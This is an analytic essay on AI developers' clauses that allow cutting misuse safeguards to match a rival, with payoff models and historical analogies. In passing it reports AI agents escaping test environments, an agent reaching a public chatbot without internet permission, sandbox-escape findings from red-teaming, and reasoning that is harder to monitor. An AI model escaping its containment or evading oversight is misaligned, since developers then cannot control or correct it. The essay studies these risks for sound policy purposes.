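OpenAI has put no number on "meaningfully", so this example uses a limit of 20 extra successes per 1,000 attempts, again counted in successful misuses of the rival's model. The limit is not a percentage because *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) recommends stating increases in absolute terms, since 5% more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5% more deaths from shark attacks. As long as the developer stays at or above its matching point, the largest cut it can make is 20 divided by the product of the harm ratio and the number of attempts tied to its model.

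| Case | Matching point | Lowest level that respects the limit |
|---|---|---|
| 800 switch, *h* = 1 | 0.60 | 0.70 |
| 800 switch, *h* = 2 | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| 200 switch, *h* = 1 | 0.60 | 0.85 |
| 200 switch, *h* = 2 | 0.80 | 0.875 |

In these cases, the risk test alone determines how far safeguards may fall. A promise to stay just above 0.60 would not have prevented any cut that the test allowed. The promise matters when almost nobody is tied to the developer's model, or when that model is much less dangerous than the rival's, because the risk test alone might then allow a level below the rival's. Outsiders can also check the promise more easily than the risk test. But a developer that announced only that it was still more protective than its rival would have left out the risk test, which is the more important half of the argument.

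The limit of 20 is arbitrary. A sensible limit would depend on how many attempts there are and what a success leads to. If one success in 1,000 ended in an attack that killed 5,000 people, 20 extra successes would mean 100 expected deaths. A company that did this calculation might well choose a lower limit.

### The baseline for the comparison

An increase in risk also has to be measured against a baseline. Much of the current thinking about marginal risk comes from the debate over openly released models. In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024) set out a framework for judging how much risk such models add beyond that from existing technologies. They found that existing research was insufficient to determine how much risk open models added for misuses such as cyberattacks and bioweapons, and that people who disagreed had often studied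 different parts of the problem under different assumptions.

*Risk thresholds for frontier AI* noted in 2024 that nobody had settled whether the baseline should include rivals' AI models. It added that counting the models competitors were expected to release could make each company reckless partly because it expected the others to be. Williams and colleagues explain that a principle in European transport regulation, known by its French initials GAMAB, requires a new system to be no more dangerous than the existing state of the art. A competitor-conditional clause instead compares a developer with a company that has fallen below that standard.

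In the example with 800 switchers and equally dangerous models, 100 of 1,000 attempts succeed if both companies' safeguards are at 0.90. If the rival's fall to 0.60, 370 succeed, and the developer's matching cut adds only 30 more, for a total of 400. If either company alone then went back to 0.90, it would prevent only 30 of those successes. Each company can therefore show that its own safeguards make little difference while the other's are weak, even though restoring both to 0.90 would prevent 300 of the 400 successes.

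Williams and colleagues describe a worker who falls ill after working in five asbestos mines, where exposure in any two would have been enough to cause the illness. Each mine's owner can argue that the worker would have become ill anyway, yet in some jurisdictions all the owners would be liable. Williams and colleagues suggest that an AI developer could face similar liability, especially if it had recognised a risk, installed safeguards and then weakened them because of a competitor.

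*Marginal risk is BS* rejects the idea that one developer adds only a small share of the risk. It argues that with only three to ten leading developers, one company's share should naively be a third to a tenth of the total, and that if the total is an unacceptable chance of human extinction, a tenth of it is unacceptable too. This arithmetic suits risks that add up across companies better than misuse by people who can switch to another company's model, but it is a useful check on a developer that has calculated a share close to zero.

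Shifting baselines can hide a rising total, as *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) also warns, so a developer should report both the increase caused by its cut and the total compared with a fixed date before any company relaxed its safeguards. Readers would then see that the developer's 30 came on top of the rival's 270.

### A rival with almost no safeguards

Proportional matching is much safer than wholesale relaxation against a rival at 0.60, but nearly the same against a rival at 0.02. In the latter case, with 800 switchers and equally dangerous models, 892 attempts in 1,000 succeed if the developer stays at 0.90. Exact matching raises that to 980, and dropping every safeguard raises it to 998.

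The developer's safeguards are still useful because they prevent 88 successes, all of them among people tied to its model, and would prevent 352 if there were only 200 switchers. The limit of 20 extra successes would therefore still hold the developer at 0.70 or 0.85, as it did when the rival was at 0.60. A developer that takes the risk test seriously doesn't need a separate rule to stop it from lowering its safeguards close to an unprotected rival's level. It would need such a rule if it relied instead on a promise to stay "more protective", because it could keep that promise with safeguards at 0.021.

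The harm ratio, *h*, sets another floor. When the rival has no safeguards, the matching point is 1 − 1/*h*, which is 0 for equally dangerous models, 0.50 for a ratio of 2, and 0.90 for a ratio of 10. So a rival without safeguards justifies a large cut only if its model is about as dangerous as the developer's.

This matters mostly for open-weight models, whose safeguards usually score close to 0 once people can modify the models. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measured their lag behind closed models by taking each open-weight model's score on a general index and finding when a publicly available closed model first reached it. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The leading closed model, Claude Fable 5.2,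 scored 368.

On those figures, Kimi K3.1 Pro might be a fair reference for Fable 5.1 but not for Fable 5.2. A clause should therefore compare particular models, because an open-weight model that has caught up with a company's older product is a poor reference for its newest one. Dividing 368 by 337, which gives about 1.09, doesn't estimate the harm ratio, because index points don't measure harm and a modest gain in general ability could determine whether an attempt at one crucial laboratory step succeeds.

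Other measures of the lag differ. The research group Epoch AI puts the average since January 2026 at four months on its own index. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found a gap of four to six months on public tests and eight to ten on private ones. Developers can tune their models to public tests, so the private figure may be closer to the lag an attacker would experience. A developer that wants an excuse to relax its safeguards will prefer the public figure.

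Even an accurate lag can mislead in either direction, because an attacker needs a model good enough for a particular job. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an October 2026 report in which GLM-5.3, Z.AI's open-weight model, turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the fixes. GLM-5.3's lag hardly matters for that job. But if only the closed model can design a new pathogen, the harm ratio for that kind of misuse is enormous, and an open-weight model three months behind can't serve as a reference for it.

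A fair comparison would therefore test both models on the specific misuse, with the open-weight model in its most dangerous form. Tse and colleagues report that most current evaluations still don't systematically compare open-weight models with existing tools and closed models. A developer would probably have to run the comparison itself. It should also repeat the comparison for each new model of its own, because every advance it makes raises the harm ratio again.

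### Harms that do not move between models

The switching calculation concerns people who choose a model in order to do harm. OpenAI plans separate safeguards for malicious users and for misaligned models, and the calculation fits only the safeguards for malicious users. The risk of losing control of a model adds up across companies, as the first section explained. Suppose a careful developer had a 0.2% chance of losing control and a careless one had an independent 1% chance. If the careful developer matched the careless one's safeguards, the chance of at least one loss of control would rise from about 1.2% to about 2.0%, and no users switching between models would offset any of the increase. Williams and colleagues add that several escaped models might exchange code and strategies, which would make the combined danger worse than this sum.

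The same average safeguard level can be more dangerous when harms are correlated. A level of 0.90 could mean that every attempt has a 10% chance of success, or that the safeguards stop everything on nine days in ten and nothing on the tenth, because someone has published a jailbreak that the company has not yet fixed. The average number of successes is the same, but emergency services that could handle one attack at a time may fail when ten come together. If both companies' filters have the same weakness, the jailbreak works on both models at once. A developer should look at the worst plausible week as well as the yearly average before deciding that a cut is harmless.

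A thief who steals the weights can publish an unprotected copy that is just as capable as the original, and the developer can never take it back. With the developer still at 0.90 and the rival at 0.60, all 800 switchers would use the stolen copy and succeed, raising total successes from 370 to 850. If weaker security raised the yearly chance of such a theft from 1% to 5%, the expected increase would be 0.04 × 480, or about 19 successes. That is nearly as many as the 25 added by cutting filters and other misuse safeguards to 0.65.

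There is one reasonable exception, which applies when an equally dangerous model is already free to download. A thief who publishes the developer's weights then adds little to what misusers have. Google DeepMind's September 2025 framework, which Williams and colleagues quote, allows for lower security on a model whose capabilities are not meaningfully different from those of public models with weaker security. They think the EU's code permits this comparison with open models for security, though it is less clear about other safeguards. The exception covers an older model that open-weight developers have matched. A company that used the exception would have to ensure that an intruder who reached the older model's weights could not then reach the newer ones.

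## Whether matching deters cuts or spreads them

The calculations so far have taken the rival's safeguard level as given. But a rival that expects a response may decide not to cut its safeguards, and this is the most attractive argument for a matching clause. The opposing worry is that when one company cuts its safeguards, the clause leads a second company to cut its own.

### A two-developer model

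A simple hypothetical model shows what the outcome depends on. Two developers with equally capable models both start at a safeguard level of 0.90, and a cut is the amount by which either of them lowers its level. Each developer's payoff, in arbitrary units, is

10 × (own cut − other's cut) − 3 × (own cut + other's cut).

The 10 stands for competition. A developer that cuts its safeguards further than its rival wins customers because it has lower costs and a more permissive product. The 3 stands for the harm that comes back to the developer through lawsuits, new regulation, a worse reputation for the whole industry, or its own conscience. Both numbers are invented. The formula leaves out the harm to outsiders, which is most of the harm.

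Suppose the rival cuts by 0.10. If the other developer does nothing, the rival gets 10 × 0.10 − 3 × 0.10 = 0.7. If the other developer matches the cut, neither has a competitive advantage and both bear the harm of two cuts, so each gets −3 × 0.20 = −0.6.

| Response to a cut of 0.10 | Responder's own cut | Rival's payoff | Responder's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | +0.7 | −1.3 |
| Exact matching | 0.10 | −0.6 | −0.6 |
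| Wholesale relaxation, dropping everything | 0.90 | −11 | +5 |

A rival that expects its cut to be matched does better to leave its safeguards alone, for a payoff of 0. If the responder notices the cut with probability *p*, the rival's expected payoff from cutting is 0.7 − 1.3*p* under matching and 0.7 − 11.7*p* under wholesale relaxation. Matching therefore deters the cut only if the chance of detection is above 54%, while wholesale relaxation deters it above about 6%. This is a serious point in favour of wholesale relaxation, because outsiders can barely see some safeguards.

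The problem is the responder's +5. In this model a developer gains 7 for every unit it cuts, whatever the other one does, so only its commitments hold it back, and a wholesale clause removes all of them at once. Suppose the rival has cut nothing, but the developer concludes, by mistake or because it is convenient, that the rival has cut 0.10. The developer would gain 0.7 from this error by matching and 6.3, nine times as much, by relaxing wholesale. A company with that much to gain will look hard for a trigger, and a wide range of estimates for the rival's level makes one easier to find.

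Wholesale relaxation also gives the rival no reason to stop at a small cut. Once the responder has dropped all its safeguards, the rival gets −11 if it stays at 0.80 and −5.4 if it drops everything too, so it would presumably drop everything. The responder would then lose its +5 and also end up at −5.4, and neither company would have any safeguards. Under matching, every further cut of 0.10 lowers the rival's payoff by another 0.6, so it always has a reason to stop.

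### How much of a cut to match

A developer does not have to copy the whole cut to deter it. If the rival cuts by *c* and the developer matches a share *k* of that, the rival's payoff is

10 × (*c* − *kc*) − 3 × (*c* + *kc*) = *c* × (7 − 13*k*).

This reaches zero when *k* = (10 − 3)/(10 + 3) = 7/13, or about 0.54. Any larger share makes the cut a net loss. For a cut of 0.10, the developer would need to lower its own safeguards by slightly more than 0.054.

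The share depends heavily on how much harm comes back to the rival.

| Weight the rival puts on harm | Share of a cut that must be matched |
|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 |
| 1 | 0.82 |
| 3 | 0.54 |
| 6 | 0.25 |
| 10 or more | 0 |

If a rival is indifferent to harm, a developer has to match its safeguard cuts in full, and even then the rival breaks even by cutting. It might still cut, hoping that the response will come late. So matching deters best when the rival is already fairly responsible, and it barely deters a reckless one. Stricter liability would help, since a smaller response would deter a rival that had to pay for more of the harm.

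The public has more at stake than the two developers and needs a different test of whether matching helps. When the harms from each developer's cuts add up, as with the risk of losing control of a model, a matched cut does twice as much harm as an unmatched one. A matching clause then reduces expected harm only if it more than halves the chance that the rival cuts.

For misuse, a matching clause needs to deter less to be worthwhile if attackers switch easily between models. In the previous section's example with 800 switchers, the rival's fall from 0.90 to 0.60 added 270 successful attempts, and exact matching brought the increase to 300. The clause would therefore reduce the expected number of successful attempts if it made the rival's cut more than 10% less likely. With only 200 switchers, the increases are 180 and 300, so the clause would have to make the cut more than 40% less likely.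 Nobody has measured how much a matching clause changes a rival's behaviour, so it is hard to say whether any real clause would meet this standard.

### Why a margin stops a two-developer spiral

Keeping safeguards a margin above the rival's stops the cycle in which developers use each other's cuts to justify their own, provided there are only two developers and each knows the other's level.

Suppose Developer A and Developer B each have a clause with a margin of 0.05. A falls to 0.80 for its own reasons, so B may now go down to 0.85. B is still more protective than A, so A's clause isn't triggered. To stay 0.05 above B, A would have to go back up to 0.90. The process ends after one response, with A at 0.80 and B at 0.85.

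OpenAI's wording complicates this slightly, because its trigger compares a rival's safeguards with OpenAI's commitments, not its current practice. A developer in A's position still couldn't use that clause to justify cuts. It could argue that B's 0.85 meets the trigger by falling short of the 0.90 A had once promised, but the clause also requires A to stay more protective than B, and A is already less protective.

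Exact matching would also stop after one round if both developers knew the levels perfectly, but they won't, and small errors are enough to keep a spiral going. If each underestimates the other by 0.02, exact matching takes B to 0.78, then A to 0.76, then B to 0.74, and so on. With the margin, B stops at 0.83. A then estimates B at 0.81 and adds 0.05, so its clause permits nothing below 0.86. In general, the spiral stops if the margin is at least as large as the error.

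The clauses also cannot start a race by themselves. Two developers that both follow such a clause faithfully and measure correctly stay at 0.90 indefinitely. A developer has to make the first cut for another reason, such as a rewritten policy, a rushed release or carelessness.

However, the margin also lets a small cut go unanswered. If A cuts by 0.05, B's lowest permitted level is still 0.90, and A gains 0.35. B matches any reduction beyond that, and A loses 0.06 for each extra 0.01 it cuts. A calculating rival would therefore cut by exactly the margin and stop. A rival indifferent to harm would gain 0.5 from any cut of at least 0.05, and nothing would discourage it from cutting further. A wider margin does more to stop spirals caused by measurement error but lets the rival make a larger cut unanswered, so there is no good reason to make it much wider than the likely error.

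### A third, careless developer

A margin keeps A and B from driving each other's safeguards down, but a third developer can still lead both to cut theirs. Suppose Developer C has an equally capable model and safeguards at 0.30. If both clauses count C as a rival, A and B may each cut their safeguards from 0.90 to 0.35. Neither cut permits the other developer to go lower, so there is no spiral. But if C falls to 0.10, A and B may follow it to 0.15.

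C probably won't return to 0.90 in response. The others' cuts shrink its competitive advantage from a gap of 0.60 to one of 0.05, but if C doesn't care about harm, it still prefers that small gap to having none, which is what it would have if it returned to 0.90 and the others followed.

A careless company can lower safeguards even at companies it doesn't compete with. Suppose A competes with the careless company, C, while B competes only with A. A may go to 0.35, B to 0.40, and a company that competes only with B to 0.45. Each link in the chain adds back one margin of 0.05, so it would take twelve links to get back to 0.90, and there are fewer than twelve companies at the frontier.

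This problem may already exist in cybersecurity. Constantin (2026) reported in *I take responsibility* that Anthropic said in October that GLM-5.3, Z.AI's open-weight model, nearly matched Anthropic's Mythos model at exploiting software flaws. An open-weight model scores close to zero on safeguards. If the clauses counted GLM-5.3 as a rival, both Anthropic and OpenAI could therefore cut their cyber safeguards almost to nothing without reacting to each other, and the margin would not prevent it.

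### Price-matching guarantees

Shops have for decades used a similar device, the price-matching guarantee, which promises customers that the shop will charge no more than a competitor does. The economist Steven Salop argued in *Practices that (Credibly) Facilitate Oligopoly Co-ordination* (1986) that these guarantees can weaken competition. A competitor that cuts its price wins no customers if the first shop instantly does the same, so it may as well keep its price high. Exact matching works the same way in the model, but it would keep safeguards high instead of prices.

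Some evidence supports the theory. Hess and Gerstner (1991), in *Price-Matching Policies*, compared supermarket prices in North Carolina before and after a store began matching a competitor's prices. Prices at the competing stores moved closer together and rose somewhat. Zhuo (2017), in *Do Low-Price Guarantees Guarantee Low Prices?*, found that Amazon raised its prices after two big American chains promised to match them. We would expect this if matching deters price cuts, because Amazon had less to gain from low prices once the chains promised to match them.

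Other work is less encouraging. Moorthy and Winter (2006), in *Price-Matching Guarantees*, found evidence that stores use these promises to advertise their low prices, which has little to do with deterrence. Hviid and Shaffer (1999) showed in *Hassle Costs* that the deterrent is fragile even in theory. If claiming a refund takes some trouble, a competitor can undercut by a little less than the trouble is worth, and most customers won't bother. A margin in a safeguard clause creates the same opening, as does a slow or uncertain investigation of the rival.

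The comparison with shops makes matching look more effective than it is, for two reasons. A shop can check a competitor's exact price in an advertisement, but a developer has no comparable way to check how many biological misuse attempts a rival's filter stops. More importantly, a price war always hurts the shops because both lose revenue, while weaker safeguards mostly hurt people other than the developers. Two developers that feel little of that harm could both cut safeguards without minding much, so the threat to match a cut would do little to deter it.

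### Environmental rules in American states

Research on American states tests more directly whether governments lower their standards when others do. States compete for factories, and factories cost less to run where pollution rules are lax, so the race-to-the-bottom theory predicts that each state will relax its rules when a competitor does.

Fredriksson and Millimet (2002), in *Strategic Interaction and the Determination of Environmental Policy across U.S. States*, used data from 1977 to 1994 on what manufacturers spent to control pollution, adjusted for each state's mix of industries. They found that a state's costs moved after its neighbours' did, but unevenly. States followed when already strict neighbours became stricter, but changes in lax neighbours had little effect.

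Konisky (2007), in *Regulatory Competition and Environmental Enforcement*, used annual figures from 1985 to 2000 to compare how actively each state enforced federal laws on air pollution, water pollution and hazardous waste with enforcement in the states it competed with for investment. If states were racing to the bottom, each would respond to laxer competitors and ignore stricter ones. Konisky found that states did respond to each other, but he did not find this asymmetry.

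These results weaken the claim that competitors inevitably follow the least careful one. They don't show that a careful state can get a reckless one to raise its standards, and there are good reasons to expect AI to go worse. Federal law sets minimum standards that states must meet, and the federal government can step in if a state fails to enforce them, so no state could weaken its rules very far. AI developers face no comparable minimum in most areas. Neighbouring states also go through the same recessions and shifts in public opinion about pollution, which can make their policies move together even if neither state is responding to the other. Statistical controls remove only part of this effect. None of the states had promised to weaken its rules if a competitor did, so the studies provide little evidence about what such a promise would do.

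### Proportionate retaliation between countries

International law has a rule that resembles proportional matching. If one country breaks an obligation, the injured country may suspend some obligation of its own in return, which lawyers call a countermeasure. The United Nations' International Law Commission set out the conditions in its *Articles on Responsibility of States for Internationally Wrongful Acts* (2001). A countermeasure must be "commensurate with the injury suffered", taking into account how serious the breach was. It must aim to get the other country to comply, be reversible as far as possible, and end when that country complies.

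Judges have assessed proportionality only roughly, but they have still treated it as a real limit. In 1978, a tribunal considered a dispute in which France had stopped Pan Am from switching to a smaller plane in London on its way to Paris, and the United States had moved to stop Air France's flights to Los Angeles. The tribunal said it could compare the two measures only approximately, and found the American one not clearly disproportionate. In 1997, the International Court of Justice ruled that Czechoslovakia had gone too far by unilaterally diverting most of the Danube after Hungary abandoned a joint dam project.

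Trade law is more exact. Under World Trade Organization (WTO) rules, retaliation must be equivalent to the trade the injured country has lost. Arbitrators can check the figure, which matters because injured countries tend to ask for too much. When the European Union kept its ban on hormone-treated beef, the United States claimed losses of $202 million a year, and in 1999 the arbitrators allowed $116.8 million. A developer that estimates its rival's shortfall is also tempted to overstate it, and without an arbitrator, no one can reduce the estimate.

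Measured retaliation of this kind sometimes works, but it can fail if the other side cares enough about what it is doing. In 2002 arbitrators allowed the European Union to retaliate by up to about $4 billion a year against American tax breaks for exporters. The EU began raising tariffs in 2004, and Congress repealed the tax breaks that year. But Europe kept its ban on hormone-treated beef through a decade of American tariffs, and a 2009 deal eased the dispute by giving American producers a quota for hormone-free beef.

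The analogy is limited because tariffs and weakened safeguards harm different people. A tariff falls largely on the offending country's exporters, who can press their government to comply, though it also hurts the retaliating country's shoppers. If a developer weakens its biological safeguards to match a rival, the victims may be people with no connection to either company and no influence over them. The Commission's articles forbid countermeasures that affect obligations to protect fundamental human rights. If safeguards against mass-casualty weapons were considered obligations of that kind, the legal comparison would count against any matching, even if it was proportionate.

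### Matching a promise within a day

The clearest recent case of one AI developer matching another involved adding a safeguard rather than cutting one. On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay asking the industry to improve its models more slowly. In it he unilaterally committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing, employee-like access, and asked governments to require other frontier companies to do the same (Amodei, 2026). *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman called this a great idea and said within a day that OpenAI would match it. Elon Musk, who runs xAI, posted "Dario is right" but made no commitment for xAI.

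Altman's promise about evaluators looks like a response to Amodei's, but OpenAI's wider interest in slowing down was older. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had said the Sunday before that he expected AI companies to slow down voluntarily for safety reasons (Insurance Journal, *OpenAI Top Scientist Urges ‘Extreme Caution’ With Pace of AI*, 2026). In an interview the day before Amodei's essay, Altman suggested that the companies would work out a joint plan (Oreskovic, *OpenAI's Sam Altman hints at pact with other AI companies*, 2026). He had also told staff that week that OpenAI might slow its most advanced work, perhaps together with other developers, though he was unsure that all of them would agree. The Hugging Face break-in and a researcher's public resignation from Anthropic had put both companies under pressure, and each might have acted without the other.

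A promise is much easier to match than a safeguard. Altman could match Amodei's words in one public post, but OpenAI didn't announce even a first phase until 16 November, and that phase fell short of what Amodei had described. Constantin reported that Anthropic's version included desks, badges, company laptops and the right to publish findings. Transluce, for example, has neither an employee's access to OpenAI nor unrestricted freedom to publish.

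Anthropic should face the same test, because comparing its promise with OpenAI's practice would be unfair to OpenAI. In Amodei (2026), *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Anthropic's chief executive says the company has since begun working with embedded evaluators, but that alone doesn't establish how freely they can work or publish.

Even full access for evaluators would not be a matched safeguard in the sense used here, because evaluators don't themselves stop anyone from getting help with a weapon. Good evaluators could make safeguards easier to compare and embarrass a company into improving them, but this effect is indirect and may take months to appear.

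In the payoff model, a developer that raises its safeguards from 0.90 to 0.95 alone loses 0.35, because the competitive disadvantage outweighs the small reduction in harm. If the other developer fully matches the improvement, both gain 0.30. If the other promises to match but delivers only half the improvement, the first developer loses 0.025. It again breaks even when the other delivers about 54% of the match. A developer that expects others to announce matching safeguards but not fund them therefore has little financial reason to go first.

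### Pauses that followed accidents

OpenAI's two training pauses both followed its own accidents. The July pause came after the Hugging Face break-in. The September pause came after an agent working on a search task, with no permission to use the internet, found a way to send queries to a public chatbot (Kahn, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped*). OpenAI said it would stay paused until it had confirmed that it had closed the gap and had tested the system further against attack. It also said it expected to "hit pause" again as other problems emerged (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). It did not make resuming training or pausing again depend on what Anthropic or anyone else did.

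Anthropic took similar steps at about the same time. 北京商报's *OpenAI再次暂停前沿模型训练* (2026), a Chinese newspaper report, says that Anthropic had moved about 150 engineers to safety and reliability work and paused non-essential training after its own models got out of test environments. Similar accidents at the two companies are a simpler explanation for the timing than the companies matching each other.

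The same report says that the September pause did not affect ChatGPT or OpenAI's public service for software developers, so OpenAI gave up research time rather than immediate sales. Research time still matters in a close race. But a stricter filter on a product that customers already pay for is a different sacrifice, and it is the kind of safeguard most likely to tempt a company to cite a rival as a reason to drop it.

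### The case for a race to the top

Amodei argues that careful companies can change what their competitors want to do. Part 2 of his essay describes how this "race to the top" works: companies can adopt safety techniques that others publish, detailed risk reports help the public hold the industry to account, and good practices attract staff. He asks recruits who choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that after a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

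If he is right, the competitive weight of 10 in the payoff model is too high, at least for some safeguards. A developer that loses good researchers whenever it cuts a safeguard gains less from cutting it, and if the weight fell below 3, cuts would lose money even if no rival responded. The account is plausible, and other companies may well recognise it. But it comes from the head of the company it praises, and without a list of the practices and when competitors adopted them, it is hard to tell how often the effect occurs or whether competitors' safeguards improved.

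Amodei gives evidence that competition can also penalise strict safeguards. In an October post he listed nine decisions that he said had hurt Anthropic commercially. According to Constantin, they include holding back Mythos-class models from general release from February to June, until stronger cyber safeguards were ready, and adopting biological safeguards so strict that rivals sometimes use them as a selling point against Anthropic. If rivals can win customers this way, the competitive weight for biological filters is not zero. Amodei says Anthropic kept the filters anyway, although no clause required it to, and that counts in its favour.

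Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, thinks this strategy has a hidden drawback. He points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that Anthropic races to build more powerful AI in order to lead on safety, which draws competitors into both races. He thinks this is a poor trade because he considers Anthropic's idea of "the top" badly inadequate. He also suspects that some candidates praise a safety practice mainly to seem a good fit at Anthropic, which would mislead the companies they reject about what recruits care about. Amodei accepts part of the criticism, saying that being ahead accelerates the whole field and that a company can still lead on safety from second place, though less powerfully.

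A safeguard level measures only part of the danger, so two companies could match each other's improvements while expected harm rises. If both improved their filters from blocking 90% of misuse attempts to blocking 95%, but each successful attempt did ten times as much harm, five attempts in 100 would get through instead of ten, and expected harm would be five times as high.

### The statements of 30 November

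On 30 November, both companies published statements about slowing down, within hours of each other. *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that Anthropic had delayed the main training of its next model until at least January. Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research meant to make future models more capable. Amodei stressed that no security incident had prompted the delay, which sets it apart from OpenAI's pauses.

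Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, wrote mostly about what all AI developers should do. They proposed that companies agree on limits to how capable AI becomes relative to people, and that no one pass a limit without first proving that safeguards are adequate. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they didn't say in their post where the first limit should be, who would check that companies obeyed it, or what would happen to a company that didn't. On OpenAI's own conduct, Altman and Brockman cited the September pause, which they said had come "at a real competitive cost".

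Amodei also wants binding rules for everyone, and his essay set out principles for a law. But he also announced steps that Anthropic was already taking, while Altman and Brockman's main proposal depended on other companies' agreement. A company that responds only with a similar conditional proposal has not raised any safeguard. The proposed limits would be based on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Perplexity could help show how capable a model is, but it doesn't measure how well a company protects the model.

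OpenAI wants shared rules so that cautious companies don't fall behind, a disadvantage the payoff model counts as a loss of 0.35. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* combines collective action by developers with government measures that shift their incentives. Shifting incentives amounts to changing the 10 and the 3 in the model instead of relying on rivals' responses to each other. It would work on a developer that doesn't care about harm, which matching can't reliably influence.

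Formal agreement between developers faces legal and political obstacles. Amodei asked Washington for a narrow antitrust exemption so that competitors could discuss safety standards and the pace of development. According to Constantin's September report, the European Union stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004. President Trump said the same month that the United States would not be "putting on brakes". A published matching clause is more practical in one respect, because a company can adopt it without talking to a competitor.

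Developers promised to do more and paused after accidents in the autumn, but none appears to have publicly lowered a safeguard and given a rival's weaker one as the reason. Recent alarming accidents at both companies and close attention from lawmakers are more likely to have made them reluctant than the threat of matching. Conditional promises have spread, however. In February 2026, ten months after OpenAI published its clause, Anthropic made some of its commitments depend on competitors. Anthropic gave its own reasons and may have reached the idea independently, but two leading developers now have policies under which a competitor's conduct can change what they owe the public.

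## Fast relaxation and slow restoration

If a developer may lower its safeguards because a rival's have lapsed, it should raise them again when the rival recovers. Raising them usually takes longer than lowering them, though. A developer can switch off a filter in an afternoon, but restoring it may take months of engineering, testing and arguments with customers.

The relaxation speed, *d*, is the share of the gap to the permitted level that a developer closes at each review when lowering its safeguards, and the restoration speed, *u*, is the share it closes when raising them. A developer that drops to the permitted level in one review and later closes a tenth of the remaining gap at each monthly review on the way back up has *d* = 1 and *u* = 0.1.

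### Why safeguards come back slowly

A company can easily save computing power by switching off monitoring, but it is hard to take that power back later. OpenAI reported in August 2026 that its expanded monitoring had an overhead of roughly 20%. At that rate, every 100 units of model work need about 20 units of monitoring, so switching the monitoring off would free a sixth of the total. Research teams would soon use the freed computing power for more model runs. To restore the monitoring, the company would then have to find 24 new units (20% of 120) or shut down a sixth of the work.

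eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) describes this cost as a fifth of an advanced computing cluster, which is too high, since the share would be only a sixth even if OpenAI monitored everything. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring*, the company did not say how much of its computing it monitors. It did say that it would not pass the cost on to customers, although it doesn't expect to make a profit until at least 2030. Andrew Freedman, of the AI safety group Fathom, thought OpenAI's effort looked genuine but that its duration would depend partly on market pressure. So far OpenAI seems to have kept it up. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026), published ten weeks later, describes a working system with several automated layers and a human response.

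The engineering needed to restore a safeguard also takes time. Immediately after the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI stopped its most advanced models from running in research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that reached the internet. It fairly quickly restored a limited, safer way to run code, but it had to check every other workload individually, and a significant number were still waiting in mid-August. After the September pause, OpenAI resumed training only in October, following what The Jakarta Post called a security overhaul (*OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). During the overhaul, OpenAI used its strongest models to attack the new defences, and OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment* lists escapes from hardened virtual machines and new paths to the internet among the findings. A company that rebuilds a safeguard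 can't assume that it works as well as the old one did.

In both cases OpenAI reduced the danger immediately by stopping the risky work while it rebuilt. A developer with weakened filters could do the same by withdrawing the dangerous ability until it had restored them. Slow restoration therefore partly reflects the developer's choice to keep selling the model in the meantime.

Customers are another obstacle to restoring safeguards. Anthropic found that an early version of its filters against weapons-related misuse needed 23.7% more computing power and refused an extra 0.38% of harmless requests. Customers who have spent a year without those refusals will notice when they return. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a replacement that flagged only 0.05% of real traffic, but testers spent more than 1,700 hours attacking it, roughly a working year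 for one person. A developer that had moved its testers to other projects would have to find time for that work again.

Some safeguards are hard to restore once a company has dropped them. Companies watch for misbehaviour partly by reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts. Fortune (2026) reported that Astra uses a cheaper method of computation that leaves part of this reasoning outside ordinary language, and The Stack quotes OpenAI's model card on a "substantial decrease" in how well people can monitor it. OpenAI's chief scientist said he wanted to prevent "a race into unmonitorability" set off by confused reporting, according to The Next Web (2026). He had reason to worry, since a competitor that believed OpenAI had given up readable reasoning for efficiency might do the same, and could not reverse that choice without building a different model. Publishing a model's weights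 is even harder to reverse, because nobody can recall the copies.

### A lapse that lasts one month

Suppose a rival's safeguards fall from 0.90 to 0.60 for a month, perhaps because of a faulty update, and then recover. A developer with a margin of 0.05 drops at once to 0.65. When the rival recovers, the developer heads back to 0.90, its own original standard, closing 10% of the gap each month. After *n* months its level is

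0.90 − 0.25 × 0.9ⁿ.

| Months after the rival's recovery | Developer's level |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.65 |
| 3 | 0.72 |
| 6 | 0.77 |
| 12 | 0.83 |
| 24 | 0.88 |

Restoring safeguards slowly can do far more harm than the rival's lapse that led the developer to cut them. In the earlier example of 1,000 attempts a year, 800 of them by switchers, the rival's lapse adds about 22 successful attempts during the bad month and the developer's cut adds 2. Once the rival recovers, the developer has the weaker safeguards, and the switchers move to the developer's model. Over the next year, the developer's shortfall adds about 135 successful attempts, six times as many as the rival's lapse, to the 100 that would have happened with both companies at 0.90.

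The rival may not stay at 0.90 either. If it has its own matching clause with the same margin, it can point to the developer's 0.65 and drop to 0.70. Each company would then be citing the other's weak safeguards to justify its own, months after the faulty update that started the decline.

Repeated lapses are worse because the developer never finishes recovering. If the rival had one bad month every year, its average level would be about 0.88. The developer's would be about 0.74, even though its clause was supposed to keep it more protective than the rival.

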